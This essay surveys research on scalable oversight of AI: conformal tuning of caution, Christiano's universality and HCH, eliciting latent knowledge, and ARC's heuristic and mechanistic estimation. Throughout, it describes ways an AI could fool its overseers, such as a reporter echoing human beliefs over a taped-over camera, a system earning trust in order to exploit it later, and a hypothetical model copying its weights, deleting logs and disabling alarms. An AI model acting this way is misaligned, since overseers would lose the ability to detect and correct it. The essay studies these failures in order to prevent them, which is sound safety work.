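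Training may also fall short when neither side is deliberately underperforming. A model may have learned from many examples that an answer is right, but be unable to give an argument for it that a judge can check. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment with mathematics problems did not establish that the play was close to a global equilibrium.

UK AISI supports research on asymptotic guarantees, which Resolution is also pursuing, and on ways to show that training converges. UK AISI expects the guarantees to form one part of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behaviour and evidence from its internal workings.

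### Controlling the rate of violations during use

A different approach leaves the trained model alone and adjusts how much freedom it has while it works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an agent propose several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action a score U for usefulness. Several weaker overseers also score the actions, and the penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

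U − λΔ,

where λ sets how cautious it is. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss that people are willing to accept and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one violation.

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes. After T actions,

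average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT).

If λ gets high enough, the system always chooses the fallback. As long as the fallback causes no loss, λ then falls. This means λ can't keep growing, so the last term shrinks as T increases. For example, if λ starts at 0 and the system always chooses the fallback once λ reaches 2, the average loss is at most about 7.1% after 1,000 actions and 5.02% after 100,000.

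This result uses conformal decision theory, a method for keeping a long-run error rate near a target without assuming anything about how the inputs arise. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of situations. But it limits only the average error over that sequence, so a single action could still be disastrous.

The method also needs an accurate loss after every action, which an overseer may be unable to supply if the harm is hidden or appears years later. And it needs at least one weaker overseer to score a harmful action differently from the fallback. If none does, Δ is zero and raising λ has no effect on that action.

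Overman and Bayati tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, violation rates were close to the chosen targets.

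A stricter target alone doesn't make this a worst-case guarantee. With a target of zero and the same settings, each violation would raise λ by 0.1, so the agent could commit 20 violations before λ reached 2. Developers could prevent those violations by starting λ at 2, but the system would then always choose the fallback.

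## Does a worst-case guarantee need a formal account of reasoning?

Overseers can penalise a harmful action only if they can tell that it is harmful, and a system may use information they lack. Suppose a writing assistant copies a paragraph from an obscure book. The overseers can't search every book, so they reward the paragraph as original work. To prevent this, they would have to know everything relevant that the assistant knows about its own output. In 2019 Christiano published a series of posts on whether amplification or debate could produce overseers who know this much.

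### What the overseer has to know

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano compares the beliefs of an overseer, A, with those of the system it oversees, C. People can find out what A believes by asking it. But C may be hiding something or may not use language at all, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For example, someone could watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer which positions it rates highly. Similarly, if a program outputs 1 for the number 97 but would have output 0 if 97 were not prime, then in this sense it knows that 97 is prime. The method of ascribing beliefs must not supply the knowledge itself, so a program that answers yes to everything doesn't count as knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

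Christiano doesn't require A to be more accurate than C on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes change a related belief in the wrong direction. Instead, he takes the point of view of an observer, such as the developers. A dominates C if, for every quantity X with a limited range and every simple fact Φ about what A and C believe,

E[X, given Φ] = E[A's estimate of X, given Φ],

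where E is the observer's expectation. Suppose A puts a bridge's chance of collapse at 2%, while C acts as though it were 40%. If A dominates C, an observer who learns both figures should settle on 2%, because the observer expects A to have taken account of whatever led C to 40%. Universality means that A can dominate any computation C when A has only slightly more computing power than C.

A universal overseer would notice the copied paragraph, because the assistant's output depended on the book. It would also notice any working backdoor that the system had put in a computer design. If the system always chooses the action that A rates highest, the observer must expect that action to be the best one available, because the observer trusts A's ratings over anything the system believes.

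Christiano hoped to apply universality to the tree of people, since harmful ideas might spread through a very large tree. Before accepting an answer, people in the tree would look for the strongest argument that something had corrupted the work behind it, and judge that argument. They would do this three times and take the majority verdict, which guards against chance errors but not against an input that misleads them every time.

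### Trust in place of a theory

Christiano wanted to define universality in terms of justified belief, but he had no idea how to define justified belief. Philosophers had long worked on the question without making enough progress for his purposes. He used the observer's trust instead, so that people could ask whether an overseer was good enough without first defining good reasoning.

He also thought an overseer could often learn to trust a method from its record. Suppose C searches through many programs, finds one that predicts past events well, and uses it to predict new ones. If the program reasons from readable rules, such as "Bob's eyes twitch when he lies", the overseer can work out how well those rules explain the past events. If the rules do this much better than the alternatives, they are probably true. The overseer can then use them to reach the same conclusions as the program.

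Some successful methods may be much stranger. In one of Christiano's examples, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one entry. The other entries may encode accurate beliefs about the world, but nobody has said what the rows and columns stand for. The overseer would have to find an interpretation that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why the forecasts succeed. Christiano hoped the right interpretation would be simpler than two separate explanations, and therefore more probable. He called this speculative, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning he could apply to such a case.

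The definition also depends on who the observer is. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from Bob's point of view. This is a problem for a low-bandwidth overseer, which lacks some knowledge that people normally have. A reader asked why anyone should trust a safety judgement from such a limited point of view. Christiano replied that people should be fairly reassured if someone who knew little chemistry would expect a system to be safe, even though a chemist might foresee a disaster. He regarded the problem as a defect of his definition and hoped for a better one.

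### Could the tree match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu tested the idea on a difficult case in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). His argument has three premises:

1. If HCH is universal, it must dominate an AI theorem-prover that reasons the way Ramanujan did.
2. To do so, it must reproduce the intuitions that led to his theorems.
3. Explicit steps in words are enough to check his theorems, but there is no reason to think they can reproduce those intuitions.

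It follows that there is no good reason to think HCH is universal. Zhu supports the third premise by saying that no mathematician since Ramanujan has reasoned the way Ramanujan did. He is less sure of the second premise and allows that he may have misunderstood what universality requires.

One reply was that Ramanujan's intuition was less mysterious than people suppose. Zhu quotes a story about a puzzle in which houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The puzzle is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a nested fraction that contains the answers for streets of every length.

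The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, or (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. According to the reply, an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute, and Ramanujan had spent a lot of time on such problems. The reply also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan worked out every step. If he did, people who could imitate today's best mathematicians could also imitate Ramanujan.

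Another reply accepted that the intuition might be opaque but suggested that HCH could study the process behind it. The tree would work out why the theorem-prover succeeds and then reason the same way. This seems possible in principle, but Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation using only a fixed multiple of the steps needed to run it. For a prover that takes a billion steps, HCH would need ten billion if the multiple is ten, but a billion billion if the number grows with the square of the prover's steps. Understanding the prover might also require new mathematics, such as a better theory of how to judge claims before proving them.

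Christiano rejected the second premise. A universal overseer may rely on an intuition because it has worked, without reproducing it. It has to do more only when the intuition reflects further facts that nobody can check. He thought the dangerous case was a process that outputs true statements to earn people's trust and plans to exploit that trust later. To dominate such a process, the overseer must know about the plan, which none of the theorems would reveal. Ramanujan's case is therefore a weaker objection than it appears, because a harmless intuition with a good record needs no further explanation.

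### Learning the prior

In 2020 Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a training method in which people would decide how to generalise from questions they can check to questions they can't. A neural network that learns from examples may generalise in ways people would find absurd, because it is biased towards some patterns over others. In Bayesian terms, it has the wrong prior, meaning the wrong assumptions about what is plausible before any evidence.

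Instead of training a network to answer directly, developers would search for a body of notes, z, that helps people to explain the known examples. With questions xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, they would choose the notes with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes, and the second measures how well people who accept them would predict the known answers. People, or a model that imitates them, would then use the best notes to answer new questions.

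If a theorem-prover has been right every time anyone checked, one set of notes might describe it as reliable and another as reliable only on claims that people can check. Both descriptions fit the record perfectly, so their relative probability depends only on the prior. If people initially find the first 99 times as plausible, they will be 99% sure of it after one check and still 99% sure after a million. A reader worried that the second description might keep a probability of almost 50%, which would be far too high for a scheme that relies on many such judgements.

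To compete with a large neural network, the notes might have to contain as much information as the network's weights. Nobody could read them all, so people would have to judge them through amplification or debate. Developers could store the information in another neural network instead, but they would then need a way to find out what that network has learned.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano founded ARC in 2021. That December he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which made the problem more concrete. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the forecast may look fine even though the predictor has modelled the theft. Developers therefore train another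 part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

A good reporter translates the information inside the predictor into answers, while a bad one outputs what a person would believe after watching the video. If people label only examples they understand, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training. Their answers differ when the camera is fooled, because the bad reporter's answer is then that the diamond is safe.

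The researchers looked for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposed a training method and a "breaker" described a way it could produce the bad reporter. One plausible story could defeat a proposal, even if it seemed unlikely. For example, the builder could use amplification to help people label harder examples, but the predictor might still understand something that the assisted people didn't. The bad reporter would then imitate the assisted people. The builder could instead penalise slow or complicated reporters, since imitating a person takes a lot of computation. But if the predictor's concepts were very different from human ones, translating them might take even more computation.

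ARC held a contest for new proposals and paid out $274,000 in 2022, but no entry solved the problem in the worst case. Some of the proposals may still work in practice, because real networks may use concepts close enough to human ones for a simple method to succeed. The game ruled out any method that relied on this similarity.

In a December 2022 discussion published by Conjecture, an AI safety company, Christiano described a planner and a supervisor within the same model, trained on the same data. His work concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding to answer questions. He also thought developers could test methods for understanding a model's internals before models became dangerous.

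The counterexamples led ARC towards formal explanations. The good and bad reporters give the same answers in training, so ARC could tell them apart only by the reasons behind those answers. To cover every case the breaker might invent, ARC needed a definition of a reason that applied to any computation, including those no person could follow.

### Estimates that further arguments can change

A mathematical proof would give such a reason, but few interesting facts about a large network are likely to have proofs short enough to find. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu therefore studied a weaker kind of argument in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A heuristic estimator is a program 𝔾 that takes a precisely defined quantity Y and a list of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns an estimate:

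𝔾(Y given π₁, …, πₙ).

The estimate can change whenever someone adds an argument. Under the presumption of independence, the estimator treats two quantities as unrelated until an argument connects them. By default, it therefore estimates the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The chance that a number near n is prime is about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we assume that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, the chance that both are prime is about 1/(ln n)². Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of pairs below one million. Further arguments then revise that estimate.

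| Arguments used so far | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| How common primes are, with independence | 6,247 |
| If n is odd, n + 2 is odd too | 12,494 |
| One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3 | 9,370 |
| The same reasoning for every larger prime | 8,248 |

The second row doubles the estimate because when n is odd, the other number is odd too. The third reduces it by a quarter because both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only a third of the time, where independence would predict four-ninths. The true count is 8,169. No step in the table proves that count, and the first correction makes the estimate worse. An estimator given only some of the relevant arguments can therefore be far off without any sign of the error in its output.

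### What an explanation would be for

A formal account of reasoning could help estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

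Suppose the conditions are that the model copies its weights, deletes a log and disables an alarm. A further argument might show that deleting the log and disabling the alarm require the same password, so a model that does one has a 50% chance of doing the other. The estimate then rises by a factor of half a million, to 5 × 10⁻¹³. Over a trillion runs, the expected number of catastrophes rises from one millionth to one half.

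ARC would then train the model to reduce this estimate. Unlike ordinary training, this could in principle penalise a failure that never comes up, because the estimate accounts for how the failure might happen.

Another use would be to flag good behaviour with an unfamiliar cause. In the vault example, an explanation of the training data would trace the camera's image back to the diamond. If a new plan also produces an image of the diamond, but the explanation no longer accounts for it, the system warns people. They don't have to notice the photograph over the lens or understand the explanation. But harmless new causes, such as a new kind of light bulb, may also trigger the warning. And if tampering was common in the training data, the explanation might account for it too, so the system wouldn't warn anyone.

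### How much structure there is to find

All this assumes that there are explanations for what networks do. Christiano defends this assumption in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as the centre's executive director. If simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, people may be surprised, but they can usually work out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the idea that striking patterns have reasons the "no-coincidence principle". Networks appear to be an exception, since nobody can analyse GPT-5.6's weights to predict how often it will solve a type of maths problem, but Christiano thinks it is very likely that they are just more complicated than anything people have explained so far.

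In 2025 Neyman stated a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random rearrangement would send about 1,000 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it sends none of them to such outputs is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with property P almost certainly has it for a reason.

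The conjecture is that some fast checker can recognise such reasons. Every circuit with property P must have a reasonably short explanation that the checker accepts, and at least 99% of random circuits must have no explanation that it accepts. This is easier than proving that a circuit has the property, because the checker may also accept explanations for a few circuits that don't have it. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and even if it is true, it might not be possible to find the explanations in a reasonable time.

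### Results so far

In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for estimating how likely small language models were to produce certain rare words, with probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as running the model 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the rarer words. One approach searched for inputs that made the word likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both beat plain sampling, but searching worked better. This was disappointing for the goal of worst-case guarantees, because searching fails if nobody can produce the dangerous input.

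In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton says the team then turned to simpler networks and a more general goal, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Sampling estimates a network's average output by running it on random inputs. The principle is that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own description, that would let a "mechanistic" estimator do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. A mechanistic estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure.

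ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an estimator starts with an argument that a network's average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it does not treat those outputs as evidence about the others. To reach 1, it needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

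An explanation could simply state the average without explaining it. To prevent this, ARC requires the same explanation to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC also hopes to build the explanation during training, using no more than about as much compute as training itself, so the total would at most roughly double. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network, because only a program would need to use it.

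The clearest result so far is ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer adds up the previous layer's outputs with different weights and applies a fixed rule to each sum. The usual rule keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, calculus gives an average of 0.399 after this rule, while an estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. ARC's method calculates layer by layer instead of sampling, tracking averages, spreads and some of the correlations between units.

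For networks with random weights and n units in each layer, the method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling as n becomes large. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of ten million. In some cases, it needed less than a hundredth as much arithmetic as sampling.

ARC's method did even better on rare outputs. A set of 10,000 samples has a 1% chance of including an output whose probability is one in a million. With similar computing power, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%. ARC also used the method's estimates to train one network to imitate another, though this did not outperform ordinary training.

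The method often takes longer than sampling in practice, because ARC has not adapted it to run efficiently on real hardware. It also performs less well on deeper networks. Most importantly, it works only on random networks. Training can create specific correlations that the method ignores, and ARC expects that an estimator would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, from one stage of training to the next, is still missing. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, but the contest is also about random networks.

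In *ARC's research agenda*, a mathematician moving into AI safety judges the mathematics solid but its value for safety unclear. The mathematician discloses that ARC's track of a training programme had turned them down. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks the weakest part is the bet that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training, and he gives that bet less than even odds. He still considers ARC's work the most promising single backup plan, because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC fails, it has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

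### What each answer leaves open

People who rely on informal universality expect a good enough overseer to spot whatever a system is doing, without anyone defining good reasoning. But universality depends on the observer's trust, and an overseer could win that trust with convincing but wrong arguments. Even a truly universal overseer knows only what the system knows now. A system that would turn on people after someone factors RSA-2048 may contain no belief about doing so yet. Training may also have turned an earlier search for harmful plans into fixed responses, leaving no search for the overseer to find. Evan Hubinger concluded from this that an overseer has to dominate the whole training process, not just the finished model.

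Theorems about debate treat human judgement as an oracle, so they don't need to define good reasoning. This works as long as the oracle answers the small questions it is given correctly and training finds the strategies that the theorems describe. Theorists have proved that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge to such strategies, but they have no such proof for neural networks. Resolution hopes to bring real training as close as possible to the theorems' assumptions, and to gain confidence from the theorems even if those assumptions don't strictly hold. A judge could still have a blind spot that a debater learns to exploit, and a model could still behave differently on an input that never came up in training.

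A formal explanation of the trained system addresses the unfamiliar input directly. It requires only an account of how one network produces its outputs, not the general theory of reasoning that MIRI wanted. But someone still has to define a catastrophe. ARC's sketch uses a detector made of several AI models that investigate each output, and ARC acknowledges that a cleverer model could fool them. Amplification and debate are meant to solve the problem of building a better detector, so a formal explanation would supplement a good overseer rather than replace one.

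The explanation would also give an estimate rather than a proof, and one missing argument can change an estimate by a factor of half a million. The estimate applies to a particular distribution of inputs, although developers could have an adversary choose the distribution on which the model looks most dangerous. A very low estimate on that distribution would be much stronger evidence than a million successful tests, but it would still not be a guarantee for every input.
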